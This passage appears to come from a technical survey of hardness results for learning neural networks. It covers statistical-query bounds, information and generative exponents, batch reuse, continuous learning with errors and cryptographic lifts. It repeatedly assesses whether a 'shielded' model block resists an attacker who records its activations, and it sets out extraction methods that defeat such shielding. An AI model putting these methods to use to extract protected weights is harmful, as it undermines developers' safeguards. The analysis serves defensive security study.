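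Vempala and Wilmes proved lower bounds for learning polynomials of degree D when the inputs are drawn uniformly from a sphere. Each target applies a fixed polynomial to w · x, where w is a hidden direction. Learning these targets takes d^(Ω(D)) correlational queries, and similar bounds hold for Lipschitz queries and for outputs with Gaussian noise. For the last two bounds, Vempala and Wilmes first divide the outputs by the largest possible value. For fixed D, that value is of order d^(D/2) times a typical output, so a learner that squares the scaled outputs gets numbers too small to be useful.

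They also proved that gradient descent can nearly match this limit by training only the output weights of a wide network with random hidden weights. With d^(O(D)) units and examples, the network's error approaches that of the best polynomial of degree D, for suitable combinations of target and nonlinearity. On the alternating networks, polynomials of degree below k/2 are no better than always guessing zero, so this guarantee is useful only once D reaches k/2.

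| Source | Target functions | Queries covered | Proved cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song, Vempala, Wilmes and Xie, 2017 | Sigmoid networks with large weights | Lipschitz, limited tolerance | 2^(Ω(d)) queries |
| Vempala and Wilmes | Polynomials of degree D | Correlational; Lipschitz or noisy after scaling | d^(Ω(D)) queries |
| Goel and colleagues, 2020 | ReLU or sigmoid networks of width k | Correlational | d^(Ω(log k)) queries |
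| Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2020 | ReLU networks of width k | Correlational | d^(Ω(k)) examples or 2^(d^Ω(1)) queries |

Even lower bounds for the full SQ model do not apply to algorithms that work with individual examples. The standard example is learning parity functions, where the label indicates whether a hidden subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. Different parity functions are uncorrelated, and no SQ algorithm can learn them efficiently. Gaussian elimination can find the subset from slightly more than d noise-free examples by solving linear equations modulo 2. Lattice reduction is also outside the SQ model because it uses the precise digits of each output to search for small whole-number relations among exact values.

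### Does the bound protect a shielded block?

The theorem shows only that no CSQ algorithm learns every network of a given width, so a developer can't conclude from it alone that the shielded block is safe from an attacker who uses gradient descent. To apply the theorem to that block, the developer would need evidence that the block resembles the hard examples.

An ordinary trained block probably does not have this cancellation, because small changes to the weights destroy it. An alternating network with 64 units and output weights of 1 and −1 has an average square of only about 0.0016. If we change each output weight by a random 1%, the resulting change in the function has an average square of about 0.0032, twice that of the original function. About 98% of that is in degrees 0 to 2, where correlational queries are efficient, and the weight vectors in those averages reveal the hidden plane.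 In a block with many outputs, the cancellation would have to occur in every output, since a single exception could reveal the plane.

The network's small output is also a problem because the theorem measures error relative to the target's average square. In absolute terms, always guessing zero for this 64-unit network gives an error of only 0.0016. If the model adds the network's output to other activations of ordinary size, an attacker could leave the network out with almost no effect on the model. The developer could scale up the output to make it matter, but this would also scale up the effect of the 1% changes.

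The attacker's gradient descent may also fall outside the theorem, because ordinary training passes over the same recorded data many times. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) describes how two consecutive steps on the same batch can introduce a nonlinear function of the outputs. The first step changes the weights by an amount that depends on y, and the second multiplies the resulting gradient by y again. Changing the loss to the average absolute error has a similar effect, because the gradient then depends on the sign of h(x) − y, which is not a correlational query. An attacker can also compute the squared-output matrix before training.

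The lower bounds also depend on the input distribution. The alternating construction assumes Gaussian inputs, and the proof of zero correlation for the other family needs a distribution that stays the same when we flip the sign of any coordinate. Activations that have passed through a ReLU are never negative, so they violate both conditions. The developer therefore can't cite the theorem as evidence that the block is hard to learn, although it may still be.

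Finally, the block must be large enough for the bound to matter in practice. For alternating networks with eight units and 512 inputs, the correlation of 4 × 10⁻⁵ means that the argument covers only queries estimated from fewer than about 25,000 examples. An attacker could record that many token positions from less than a hundred pages of text. At 64 units the limit rises to about 10³⁵ examples, far more than anyone could record. Even then, the squared-output matrix still reveals the plane.

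A developer who wants protection from every efficient attacker needs a hardness result that holds however the attacker uses the data. In 2022, Chen, Gollakota and colleagues proved such a result for networks with two hidden layers, under a cryptographic assumption. In October 2026, Diakonikolas and colleagues still listed as open whether a fully polynomial-time algorithm exists for networks with one hidden layer, no biases and output weights of either sign.

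## How the shape of the nonlinearity sets the number of examples

When hidden units cancel each other's low-degree parts, algorithms that use only averages need many more examples. A single unit can cause the same difficulty if its nonlinearity has no low-degree part to begin with. To isolate this effect, take a target with one unit,

y = g(w · x),

where w has length one, the inputs are standard Gaussian and the learner knows g. The only unknown is the direction w. A search over all directions needs a number of examples proportional to d, as Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024) prove in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, but it takes exponential time. How many examples an efficient algorithm needs depends on the shape of g.

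### One pass over the data

*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) introduced the information exponent s, which for a single unit is the lowest degree m ≥ 1 at which the Hermite coefficient cₘ of g is nonzero. The ReLU has exponent 1 because c₁ = 1/2. The function x² has no linear part and has exponent 2, while the third Hermite polynomial h₃ has exponent 3. A small change to g can change the exponent. For example, x³ has exponent 1, but subtracting 3x removes the linear part of its Hermite expansion and raises the exponent to 3.

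Their analysis covers one-pass gradient descent, which uses each example for a single step and then discards it. The learner fits g(v · x) and rescales v to length one after every step. Write ρ = v · w for its progress. Because v · x and w · x are Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, the prediction error is

2c₁²(1 − ρ) + 2c₂²(1 − ρ²) + 2c₃²(1 − ρ³) + …

A random starting vector has ρ of about 1/√d, or 0.03 for d = 1,000. When ρ is this small, the first nonzero term dominates, and its slope is proportional to ρ^(s−1). With a step size of δ/d, each step therefore increases ρ by about (δ/d)ρ^(s−1), leaving out constants. The time needed to find the direction depends on s:

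- If s = 1, the increase does not depend on ρ, and about d/δ steps are enough.
- If s = 2, the increase is proportional to ρ, so ρ grows exponentially and needs about (d/δ) log d steps.
- If s ≥ 3, merely doubling ρ from its starting value takes about d^(s/2)/δ steps.

Each step also moves ρ at random by about δ/d, because it relies on one example. Over T steps, these random moves add up to about δ√T/d. They stay below the starting value 1/√d only if T is at most d/δ². For s ≥ 3, T must also be at least d^(s/2)/δ, and both conditions can hold only if δ is at most d^(1−s/2). With the largest allowed step size, T is d^(s−1), which is also the number of examples because every step uses a new one.

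For d = 1,000 and ignoring constant factors, training needs 1,000 examples for ReLU, 6,900 for x² and 1 million for h₃. Ben Arous and colleagues proved that these rates are correct up to logarithmic factors when training starts with ρ > 0. Their simulations with d = 3,000 used 300,000 examples for x² and 90 million for x³ − 3x, and almost all of the data went into the initial search. When they started from ρ = 0.5 instead, training converged quickly for both targets, because the higher powers of ρ are no longer small.

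Other algorithms that use correlational queries can learn from fewer than d^(s−1) examples. The lower bound for such algorithms is d^(s/2) examples when s ≥ 2, or about 32,000 for h₃, and gradient descent on a smoothed objective reaches it up to logarithmic factors.

### Transforming the outputs first

A learner can do better still by replacing y with some function T(y) before it averages. Take the target h₃, for which E[yx] is zero. The output is positive when w · x is above √3 or between −√3 and 0, and negative otherwise. If the learner keeps only the sign of each output, the average becomes

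E[sign(y) x] ≈ −0.44w.

With d = 1,000 and 20,000 examples, the random error in this average has length 0.22, so the average already points roughly along −w.

Damian and colleagues define the generative exponent q as the smallest information exponent obtainable by transforming the output. Equivalently, it is the lowest degree m ≥ 1 for which knowing y changes the average of hₘ(w · x). They proved that a statistical query algorithm limited to polynomially many queries needs about d^(q/2) examples for q ≥ 2, under the usual conversion between tolerance and sample size. They also gave an algorithm that matches this bound. It transforms the outputs, estimates the degree-q moment tensor and contracts pairs of its indices until only a matrix or a vector remains. The matrix's leading eigenvector, or the vector itself, is a first estimate of w, and a few rounds of power iteration refine it. The algorithm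 never stores the full tensor, and its working memory is proportional to d.

Every non-constant polynomial has a generative exponent of at most 2. Suppose the learner keeps only examples whose outputs lie in a narrow window around a very large value. Far from zero a polynomial is monotonic, so these outputs come from either one short interval of w · x or two intervals on opposite sides of zero. With one interval, the average of w · x over the selected examples is clearly nonzero, which gives exponent 1. Two intervals also give exponent 1 unless they are mirror images. In that case the average of w · x is zero, but the average of (w · x)² is far above its usual value of one, so the learner can find the direction using degree 2. The intervals are mirror images for every window only if the polynomial is even.

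Bounded functions can have higher exponents. For g(z) = z²e^(−z²), Damian and colleagues prove that q = 4. Outputs above a threshold t come from inputs with |w · x| between two positive numbers a and b, where g(a) = g(b) = t. If φ is the standard Gaussian density, the integral of (z² − 1)φ(z) from a to b is aφ(a) − bφ(b). This is zero because zφ(z) = √(g(z)/2π) for positive z, and g(a) = g(b). The same holds for every threshold, and any function of the output can be built from thresholds, so no transformation of the output correlates with the degree-2 polynomial z² − 1. The odd-degree correlations are also zero because g is even.

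The table compares five nonlinearities for d = 1,000, without constants.

| Nonlinearity | Information exponent | Examples, one-pass gradient descent | Generative exponent | Examples, best SQ rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| x² | 2 | 6,900 | 2 | 1,000 |
| h₃ | 3 | 1 million | 1 | 1,000 |
| h₄ | 4 | 1 billion | 2 | 1,000 |
| x²e^(−x²) | 4 | 1 billion | 4 | 1 million |

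A developer can't raise the generative exponent by applying a one-to-one function to the outputs, because the learner's transformation can undo it. Adding Gaussian noise to the outputs weakens the signal but doesn't change the exponent either.

### Reusing the same examples

Gradient descent on the squared error uses only correlational queries if every batch is fresh, but two steps on the same batch can transform the outputs. To see how, suppose the learner trains one unit σ(v · x) from v = 0, with step size η, and consider only the part of the gradient that contains y. The first step on an example changes v to ησ′(0)yx. On the same example, the input to the unit is now v · x = cy, where c = ησ′(0)‖x‖². The second step therefore adds

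ηyσ′(cy)x.

Since ‖x‖² is close to d, a step size of order 1/d makes c a constant. The learner then averages x times a nonlinear function of y, although the objective is unchanged. For h₃, a y³ term in this function is enough, because E[y³x] is about 22w. On a fresh example, v · x would not depend on that example's own output in this way.

Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, analysed this effect for batches whose size is proportional to d. After the first step on h₃, the weights have no noticeable correlation with w, but the unit's value on each training example already depends on that example's output. A second step on the same batch turns this dependence into a correlation with w. In their simulations with d = 5,000 and 15,000 examples per batch, a single ReLU unit found part of the direction in two steps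 on the same batch, but learned nothing when each step used a new batch.

The same trick failed for h₄ because h₄ is even. An even target has the same output at x and −x, so any function of the output averages to zero when multiplied by x. Dandi and colleagues proved that gradient descent can't find the direction of an even target in any fixed number of steps with batches of this size.

More steps solve this problem. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* proves that a two-layer network can learn any single-unit polynomial target, even or not, from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors. For general targets with q ≥ 2, the guarantee is d^(q−1), which for q above 2 is worse than the best rate of d^(q/2). Unlike ordinary training, the algorithm in the proof trains the layers one after the other, draws a new batch after every two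 steps, mixes old and new weights, and gives the units randomly chosen nonlinearities. In an accompanying experiment that is closer to practice, a network with 1,024 ReLUs learned h₃ from a number of examples roughly proportional to d, using 16,384 steps of plain gradient descent on one batch. One-pass training failed even with on the order of d² examples. An attacker who trains repeatedly on recorded activations is therefore not bound by the one-pass rates.

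### Several hidden directions

*The Generative Leap* (Damian, Lee and Bruna, 2025) extends the generative exponent to outputs that depend on r hidden directions. The learner may find these directions in stages. After finding some, it can treat the input's coordinates along them as additional outputs and look for the lowest degree that reveals a new direction. The generative leap exponent is the highest degree that any stage requires.

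For example, let y = ReLU(w₁ · x) + ReLU(w₂ · x) with perpendicular weight vectors. The degree-1 average E[yx] reveals w₁ + w₂. Swapping the two units doesn't change the output, so no degree-1 average reveals w₁ − w₂, even if we transform the output first. A degree-2 average does reveal it, so the exponent is 2.

The algorithm of Damian and colleagues can be run without knowing the right transformation. At degree 1, it averages K(yᵢ, yⱼ)xᵢxⱼᵀ over all pairs of different examples, where K is large when the two outputs are similar. The leading eigenvectors of this matrix span the directions detectable at that degree. At higher degrees, the algorithm replaces xᵢ and xⱼ with Hermite tensors reshaped into matrices. It excludes terms with i = j because their noise would dominate the average. It then appends the recovered coordinates to the outputs and repeats the procedure.

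When the exponent q is at least 2, the number of examples grows as d^(q/2), which matches a lower bound for algorithms that compute low-degree polynomials of the data. The exponent is at most 2 for every continuous piecewise-linear function, including ReLU networks of any depth with biases, so a constant times d/ε² examples is enough to recover the hidden directions of such a network to accuracy ε. This agrees with the earlier finding that squaring the outputs reveals the hidden plane of an alternating network at any width.

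The multiple may be enormous, however, because it depends on the network and can grow exponentially with r. As an example, Damian and colleagues take

y = z₁² + … + z₍ᵣ₋₁₎² + sign(z₁z₂⋯zᵣ),

where the zᵢ are the input's coordinates along the hidden directions. The squares quickly reveal the space spanned by the first r − 1 directions, but not the individual directions within it. The sign term is useful only to a learner that knows them, and the paper conjectures that the total number of examples must grow exponentially with r. The theorem also assumes that r stays fixed as d grows. A feed-forward block with 4,096 inputs and 11,008 hidden units normally depends on all 4,096 input directions, so the theorem gives no useful limit for it.

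### A single ReLU, with and without misfit

The number of examples needed to learn a single ReLU depends on its bias. Let the target be ReLU(w · x + b), where w has length one and the learner knows neither w nor b. If the outputs are exact, every positive output gives the linear equation w · x + b = y, so the learner can discard the zeros and solve d + 1 of these equations. With b = 0, half of all outputs are positive, so about 2,000 examples suffice for d = 1,000. With b = −2, only 2.3% are positive, and the number rises to about 44,000.

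If the outputs contain random noise with mean zero, w can no longer be found by solving exact equations, but it can still be estimated by averaging. For Gaussian inputs, E[yx] = Φ(b)w, where Φ(b) is the fraction of inputs on which the unit is active. With b = 0 and noise variance σ², doubling the sample average of yx estimates w with a squared error of about (2 + 4σ²)d/n. For d = 1,000 and σ² = 0.1, a squared error of 0.01 takes about 240,000 examples. A least-squares fit that starts from this estimate needs only about 20,000. Zheng's algorithm for positive output weights, applied to one unit without a bias, also works when the size of the noise varies with the input, as long as the noise's overall variance is finite.

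Arbitrary misfit is harder because the outputs may differ systematically from every ReLU. An attacker who guessed the wrong nonlinearity would face this problem. For example, many language models use GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU defined by GELU(t) = tΦ(t). The average squared difference between the two functions is 0.016, so the misfit from fitting a ReLU to a GELU unit is at most 0.016.

OPT is the smallest expected squared error of any ReLU. Fitting a ReLU with error close to OPT is NP-hard for arbitrary inputs, but Gaussian inputs make much better guarantees possible. Zheng reports that Guo and Vijayaraghavan achieved an error within a constant factor of OPT for a ReLU with any bias.

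Large negative biases are difficult because the unit is so rarely active. With b = −3, the average squared output is only 0.0002, and E[yx] has length 0.00135. Suppose the outputs also contain a misfit of 0.0045(u · x) for some other direction u. The misfit's average square is a tenth of the target's, yet it adds 0.0045u to E[yx], more than three times the true signal, so E[yx] points in the wrong direction. Here the learner can fix this by keeping only outputs above 0.1, which the misfit practically never produces by itself.

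Zheng's October 2026 result for arbitrary misfit covers only units without a bias, but it treats noise and misfit separately. For one unit, the expected squared error is at most

V + C log^(9/2)(2/ε) · A + ε.

Here V is the noise variance, A is the misfit of the average outputs, and C is a constant. V has a coefficient of 1, so the predictor approaches the true function when A is zero. But for ε = 0.01 the logarithmic factor is already about 1,800, so the bound is of little use unless A is tiny.

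### Do common activations protect a block?

ReLU, GELU and SiLU, which is t/(1 + e^(−t)), all satisfy g(t) − g(−t) = t, so their odd part is t/2 and c₁ = 1/2. Without a bias, both exponents are 1, whatever the length of the weight vector.

A bias can change the information exponent, though not for ReLU, whose linear coefficient Φ(b) is always positive. GELU decreases slightly for inputs below about −0.75, so its linear coefficient can be zero. This happens with a weight vector of length one and a bias of about −1.68, and the information exponent is then 2. The generative exponent is still 1, because very large outputs occur only when w · x is large and positive. By the same argument, it is 1 for both GELU and SiLU at every bias, although a strongly negative bias makes informative examples rare.

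The gated blocks of many language models contain units of the form y = SiLU(u · x)(v · x). If u and v are perpendicular and have length one, E[yx] is about 0.21v, so degree 1 is enough to find v. The learner can then divide each output by v · x, which leaves an ordinary SiLU unit whose weight vector u can also be found with degree 1.

A developer could try to protect a network by choosing a nonlinearity with a high generative exponent, and Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues constructed smooth, bounded functions with every possible exponent. But for exponent 4 and 4,096 inputs, the best known rate is about 17 million examples, or roughly 13 million words of text, which a patient attacker could collect. The protection is also fragile. For g(z) = z²e^(−z²), the cancellation at degree 2 works only if w · x has variance exactly one. If w has length 1.1 instead, the exponent falls to 2. More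 generally, Damian, Lee and Bruna proved that when the outputs are noise-free, almost every linear change to a target's hidden coordinates gives an exponent of at most 2.

Inputs that are not centred on zero have a similar effect. If the mean of w · x is μ, then x² behaves like (z + μ)², whose linear part 2μz gives it exponent 1. Activations that have passed through a ReLU have positive means, so exponents calculated for centred Gaussian inputs may overstate the difficulty. Rapidly oscillating functions, such as a high-frequency cosine, are a separate case, since Li and colleagues prove under a cryptographic assumption that even one such unit is hard to learn from slightly noisy outputs. But choosing between ReLU, GELU and SiLU does not make a block meaningfully harder to learn, so any difficulty must come from how its units combine.

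## Cryptographic hardness and what a second hidden layer changes

A learner can avoid many of the lower bounds for gradient descent by squaring the outputs or reusing a batch. To rule out every efficient learner, theorists build a cryptographic problem into the target network. They have done this for networks with one hidden layer when the outputs contain a little noise, and with two hidden layers even when the outputs are exact.

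### How a fast learner would break a cipher

Cryptographers design functions with a secret key whose outputs on random inputs are pseudorandom. This means that no fast algorithm can distinguish a list of pairs (x, f(x)) from a list in which random numbers replace the outputs. If small networks can compute such functions, a fast learner for small networks would tell the two lists apart:

1. Run the learner on the first part of the list.
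2. Measure its predictor's average squared error on the rest.
3. Compare this with the error of the best constant guess.

Random labels are independent of the inputs, so no predictor can beat the constant guess on fresh pairs except by luck. If the labels came from f, the learner's predictor has lower error than the constant guess. Detecting an advantage of ε takes about 1/ε² test pairs. The procedure uses the learner and its predictor only as black boxes, so the argument also covers improper learners and those that work with individual examples.

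Ciphers operate on bits, and the early hardness results were about Boolean inputs. *Information Loss Is All You Need* (Qian, 2026) traces the cryptographic approach to Kearns and Valiant and credits Kharitonov with a 1995 hardness proof for uniformly random inputs. In 2022, Chen, Gollakota and colleagues gave the first hardness result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer on uniformly random bits.

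When the inputs are bits, one hidden layer is enough because it can compute any function of a weighted sum. For example, the number of ones among s chosen bits is a whole number from 0 to s, and a zigzag built from about s ReLUs can map even numbers to 0 and odd numbers to 1. With Gaussian inputs, the weighted sum can also fall between whole numbers. The network's outputs there can reveal the secret, so a hardness proof needs a different construction.

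### Continuous learning with errors

The starting point is learning with errors (LWE). The secret s is a list of n whole numbers modulo q. Each example consists of a random list a and the number a · s + e, reduced modulo q, where e is a small random error. Without the errors, a learner could find s by Gaussian elimination.

Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang introduced a version with Gaussian inputs in 2021. In continuous LWE, the secret is a direction w of length one, and each example is a pair (x, z) with

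z = γ(w · x) + ξ modulo 1,

where ξ is a small Gaussian error and γ is a large number, the frequency. Suppose γ = 45 and w · x = 0.7312. The product is 32.904, so without the error z would be 0.904, and the example does not reveal the 32. The task is to distinguish such pairs from pairs in which z is uniformly random.

An approximate guess for w is almost useless. If a vector v of length one has correlation 0.99 with w, then v · x typically differs from w · x by 0.14. Multiplied by 45, this difference wraps around the interval from 0 to 1 more than six times, so v predicts z no better than a random direction would. A method that improves its guess step by step therefore gets practically no signal until the guess is already very close to w.

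The Hermite expansion of cos(2πγ w · x) leads to the same conclusion. The share of the function's average square at each even degree is twice a Poisson probability with mean (2πγ)². If d = 512 and γ = 2√d, this mean is about 81,000, and all degrees below 79,000 together contribute less than a billionth of the average square, so no moment tensor small enough to compute contains a usable signal.

The evidence that continuous LWE is hard comes from a problem about lattices. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of n linearly independent vectors. GapSVP is the problem of deciding whether a lattice's shortest nonzero vector is shorter than a given length t or at least α times as long as t. For α polynomial in n, cryptographers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm solves GapSVP for every lattice, even on a quantum computer. The standard efficient method, which Lenstra, Lenstra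 and Lovász (LLL) published in 1982, solves it only for α exponential in n. Bruna and colleagues proved that if γ is at least 2√d and the error is polynomially small, a polynomial-time algorithm for continuous LWE would yield a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for GapSVP with polynomial α.

### A ReLU network that computes a wave

This problem connects to neural networks through periodic neurons, which are functions of the form f(x) = φ(γ w · x), where φ has period 1 and never changes faster than its argument. Given a continuous LWE example (x, z), we can calculate φ(z). Because φ has period 1, reducing modulo 1 doesn't affect its value, so φ(z) = φ(γ w · x + ξ), which differs from the neuron's exact output by at most |ξ|.

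Song, Zadik and Bruna used this step in 2021 to prove that periodic neurons are hard to learn, but only when the output errors can be chosen adversarially. The errors in the converted examples are small, but they depend on x in a complicated way, so a learner designed for independent noise might fail. Li and colleagues solved this problem in 2024 by adding much larger Gaussian noise, which hides the original error. Suppose the learner uses a million examples and tolerates output noise of standard deviation 0.01. If ξ has standard deviation 10⁻¹⁰, the whole converted data set differs from one with purely Gaussian noise by less than 0.5% in total variation, so the learner's chance of success barely changes. This error is still polynomially small, so the hardness of continuous LWE applies.

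The last step replaces the periodic neuron with a ReLU network. Li and colleagues chose a triangle wave for φ, which rises and falls between −1/4 and 1/4 with slope 1 or −1. For any whole number R, this wave equals

ReLU(t + R) − ReLU(t − R) + 2 Σₖ [ReLU(t + R + 1/4 − k) − ReLU(t + R + 3/4 − k)]

for every t between −R and R, where k runs from 1 to 2R. The first unit makes the function rise from t = −R. A quarter of a unit later, a ReLU with output weight −2 turns the slope from 1 to −1, and half a unit after that another with weight 2 turns it back. Outside the interval the expression is zero.

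Setting t = γ w · x gives a network with one hidden layer of 4R + 2 units. For d = 512 and γ = 2√d, t has standard deviation 45. With R = 272, the network has 1,090 units, and t falls outside the interval for only about one input in 500 million. In general, R must grow slightly faster than γ√(log d), so the theorem applies to widths above the order of √(d log d). The learner fails even to beat the constant guess, whose error on this wave is 1/48.

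All the units have the same weight vector, γw, and differ only in their biases and output weights. The construction needs biases and negative output weights to make the network oscillate. Without biases, every unit would have its kink at t = 0, and with only positive output weights, the network would be convex. The tensor methods that require linearly independent weight vectors do not apply because these vectors are parallel.

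Although the network depends on a single hidden direction, its hardness does not contradict Damian, Lee and Bruna's guarantee for continuous piecewise-linear functions. The constant in their guarantee grows with the number of kinks, which here grows with d.

### Exact outputs and lattice reduction

The proof of this theorem depends on the noise. Li and colleagues report that Song, Zadik and Bruna also gave a polynomial-time algorithm that learns a cosine neuron when the noise is exponentially small. The algorithm uses the LLL method, and following the exact digits shows why it works.

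Suppose yᵢ = cos(2πγ w · xᵢ) without noise. The arccosine gives a number uᵢ between 0 and 1/2 such that

γ w · xᵢ = sᵢuᵢ + kᵢ,

where the sign sᵢ and the whole number kᵢ are unknown. Now take d + 1 examples. Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are linearly dependent, so the learner can compute numbers λᵢ for which λ₁x₁ + … + λ_{d+1}x_{d+1} = 0. Multiplying each equation by λᵢ and adding them removes w:

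Σᵢ sᵢ(λᵢuᵢ) + Σᵢ kᵢ(λᵢ) = 0.

The learner has every λᵢuᵢ and every λᵢ. The unknowns are small integers, since kᵢ is rarely more than a few times γ, so the task is to find an integer relation with small coefficients among 2(d + 1) known real numbers. The learner builds a lattice in which each integer combination of these numbers becomes a vector, which is short only if the coefficients are small and the combination is close to zero. The true relation is then an extremely short vector. Once LLL finds it, the learner has every sign and every kᵢ and can solve d linear equations for γw.

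LLL may return a vector that is longer than the shortest one by a factor exponential in d. The method still works if no false relation with coefficients that large comes close to zero. There are about 2^(Cd²) combinations to exclude, for some constant C, so the learner needs each number to a precision of order d² bits, where d² is 262,144 for d = 512. Noise defeats the method because it makes all but the leading bits meaningless.

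The triangle wave has the same weakness. If the output is y, then 2γ w · x is either 2y plus an even number or −2y plus an odd number, which again leads to a whole-number relation. The networks of Li and colleagues should therefore be learnable from exact outputs, so a proof of hardness for one hidden layer without noise would need to use different networks.

If the attacker records a shielded block's outputs at 16 bits per number, LLL has far less precision than it needs. The hardness proof extends to noise-free outputs rounded to a polynomially small step. We can round the outputs of examples whose Gaussian noise is far smaller than the step. The noise changes a rounded value only if the noise-free output lies very close to a rounding boundary. We can make the noise so small that this probably happens on none of the learner's examples, so a learner for rounded noise-free outputs would also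 succeed on the noisy ones after rounding.

Li and colleagues also proved hardness for noise as small as 2^(−d^η), for any constant η below 1/2, with somewhat wider networks. At these noise levels, a fast learner would give a quantum algorithm for GapSVP that improves on LLL's exponential approximation factor. Assuming that no such algorithm exists is a stronger assumption than the one used for polynomially small noise, but finding one would still be a breakthrough.

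### Turning bits into Gaussian inputs

If a network with one hidden layer tries to hide the low-order digits itself by computing a wave with flat steps, ramps have to connect the steps, because ReLU networks are continuous. When the weights are polynomially bounded, the ramps occupy at least a polynomially small share of the inputs, so a learner with exact outputs can wait for d + 1 examples that land on ramps and use only those. A second hidden layer can remove this leak by setting the output to zero whenever an input lands on a ramp.

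Daniely and Vardi introduced such a construction in 2021. It starts with a function f of d bits that is hard to learn, and produces a network F on Gaussian inputs that is about as hard. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues describe it as a lift. The basic idea is to read each Gaussian coordinate as a bit, 1 if it is positive and 0 if not. A ReLU network can't jump from 0 to 1, so it uses a ramp:

r(t) = ReLU(t/δ) − ReLU(t/δ − 1).

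This gives the correct bit except when t is between 0 and δ. The network therefore also computes a warning b(t). One suitable choice, made from four ReLUs, is 1 on the ramp and falls to zero at −δ and 2δ. The lifted network is

F(x) = ReLU(f(r(x₁), …, r(x_d)) − C · [b(x₁) + … + b(x_d)]),

where C is large enough to make the output zero if any coordinate is on its ramp.

A learner for F would also learn f. Given a Boolean example with bits u₁, …, u_d and label y, we form an input x by drawing d Gaussian numbers, discarding their signs, and attaching a plus sign where the bit is 1 and a minus sign where it is 0. If the bits are uniformly random, x has exactly the standard Gaussian distribution. Its label F(x) equals ReLU(y − C · [b(x₁) + … + b(x_d)]), which we can calculate without knowing f. If any coordinate of x is on a ramp, F(x) and this formula are both zero. Otherwise every r(xⱼ) is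 the correct bit, so f returns y and the two are again equal.

The same conversion turns a predictor for F into a predictor for f. With δ = 1/(10d), every warning is zero on about 89% of inputs, and on those inputs F(x) equals the original label. The largest weights are then 10d, or 5,120 when d = 512, so the proof does not rely on enormous weights.

The lift adds two hidden layers, one for the ramps and warnings and one for the final ReLU. Daniely and Vardi applied it to Boolean networks with one hidden layer and obtained a hardness result for noiseless learning of networks with three hidden layers. Their result assumes that local pseudorandom generators exist. These functions stretch a short random seed into a polynomially longer string that looks random, although each output bit depends on only a constant number of seed bits.

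### Two hidden layers without noise

Chen, Gollakota and colleagues removed one of the extra layers. Their version works for functions of the form f(x) = σ(h(x)), where h takes only polynomially many values on Boolean inputs. For example, in parity, h counts the ones among the chosen bits, and σ(h) is 1 when h is odd. Such a function can be written as a sum over the possible values t of h, where the term for t is σ(t) if h(x) = t and zero otherwise.

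The lifted network needs a version of each term that also vanishes when any coordinate's warning is 1. Subtracting the warnings inside a final ReLU would cost another layer, so they use a cancelling sum. For two coordinates with warnings b₁ and b₂, it has the form

ψ(b₁, b₂) − ψ(1, b₂) − ψ(b₁, 1) + ψ(1, 1).

If b₁ = 1, the first two terms cancel and so do the last two. If b₂ = 1, the terms cancel in other pairs. Because the result is a sum, a single hidden layer can compute it if ψ is a ReLU of a weighted combination of its arguments. The first hidden layer computes the ramps and warnings, and the second computes all the cancelling sums.

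For d coordinates, the full sum has 2^d terms, too many for a small network. Chen and colleagues replaced it with a truncated version of quasi-polynomial size, with about n^(c log n) terms for a puzzle on n bits, where c is a constant. They then made n much smaller than the number of network inputs d, which makes the number of terms polynomial in d.

This method proves hardness only for very large networks. If the number of units were exactly n^(log₂ n), a hidden layer of 11,008 units would have room for a puzzle on 12 bits. An attacker could try all 4,096 subsets for a 12-bit parity.

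Applying the lift to parities gives the first lower bound against all statistical query (SQ) algorithms for ReLU networks without noise. To reach polynomially small error, such an algorithm needs either more than polynomially many queries or a tolerance smaller than every inverse polynomial in d. Squaring the outputs does not help here, because parity labels are 0 or 1.

The counterexample of Vempala and Wilmes does not apply either, because two lifted parities agree on a substantial share of inputs, so a single output does not identify the target. The bound requires no unproved assumption, and it covers tensor methods and gradient descent with added noise.

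It does not cover Gaussian elimination. A learner who knows the construction could read the bits from the signs of the inputs, discard the blanked examples, and then apply Gaussian elimination. To rule out all efficient learners, Chen and colleagues replaced parity with learning with rounding (LWR), which is LWE with rounding in place of random errors. The label shows only which of p equal intervals contains a · s modulo q. With q = 16 and p = 4, the values 8, 9, 10 and 11 all give the label 2. These labels have the form σ(h(x)), so the lift applies, with each Gaussian coordinate read as one of q values instead of a bit.

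The hardness result is conditional and covers networks with two hidden layers, Gaussian inputs and exact outputs. A polynomial-time learner with polynomially small error would give a quasi-polynomial-time algorithm for learning with rounding (LWR) with a polynomial modulus. The result depends on the assumption that no such algorithm exists, but Chen and colleagues note that they can weaken this assumption to rule out only algorithms slightly slower than polynomial time.

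In the one-hidden-layer construction, random noise hides the low-order digits that the LLL algorithm would use. A second hidden layer replaces this noise because the network itself discards those digits, and more precise recording does not recover them.

### Hardness from lattices for any number of examples

The hardness of LWR is less well established than that of LWE. Alwen, Krenn, Pietrzak and Wichs proved in 2013 that LWR with a polynomial modulus is hard if LWE is, but their proof requires fixing a limit on the number of examples before choosing the parameters. In a learning problem, the network is fixed first and the learner may then collect any polynomial number of examples, so Chen and colleagues had to assume the hardness of LWR directly.

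Qian removed this limitation in November 2026 with a different rounding rule. Each input is a random matrix M with d rows, and the secret s is a list of numbers modulo a prime q. Multiplying M by s gives d measurements v₁, …, v_d between 0 and q − 1. The rule takes the differences between neighbouring measurements and adds the last measurement to each of the first q differences. It then divides each result by q, rounds down, and sums the rounded numbers modulo q to get the label. Each rounded number is −1, 0 or 1, so the label depends only on which results are negative and which are at least q before the division.

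For a small example, let q = 3 and d = 3, with measurements 1, 2 and 2. The three results are:

- v₁ + v₃ = 3
- v₂ − v₁ + v₃ = 3
- −v₂ + v₃ = 0

Dividing by 3 and rounding down gives 1, 1 and 0, and the label is 2.

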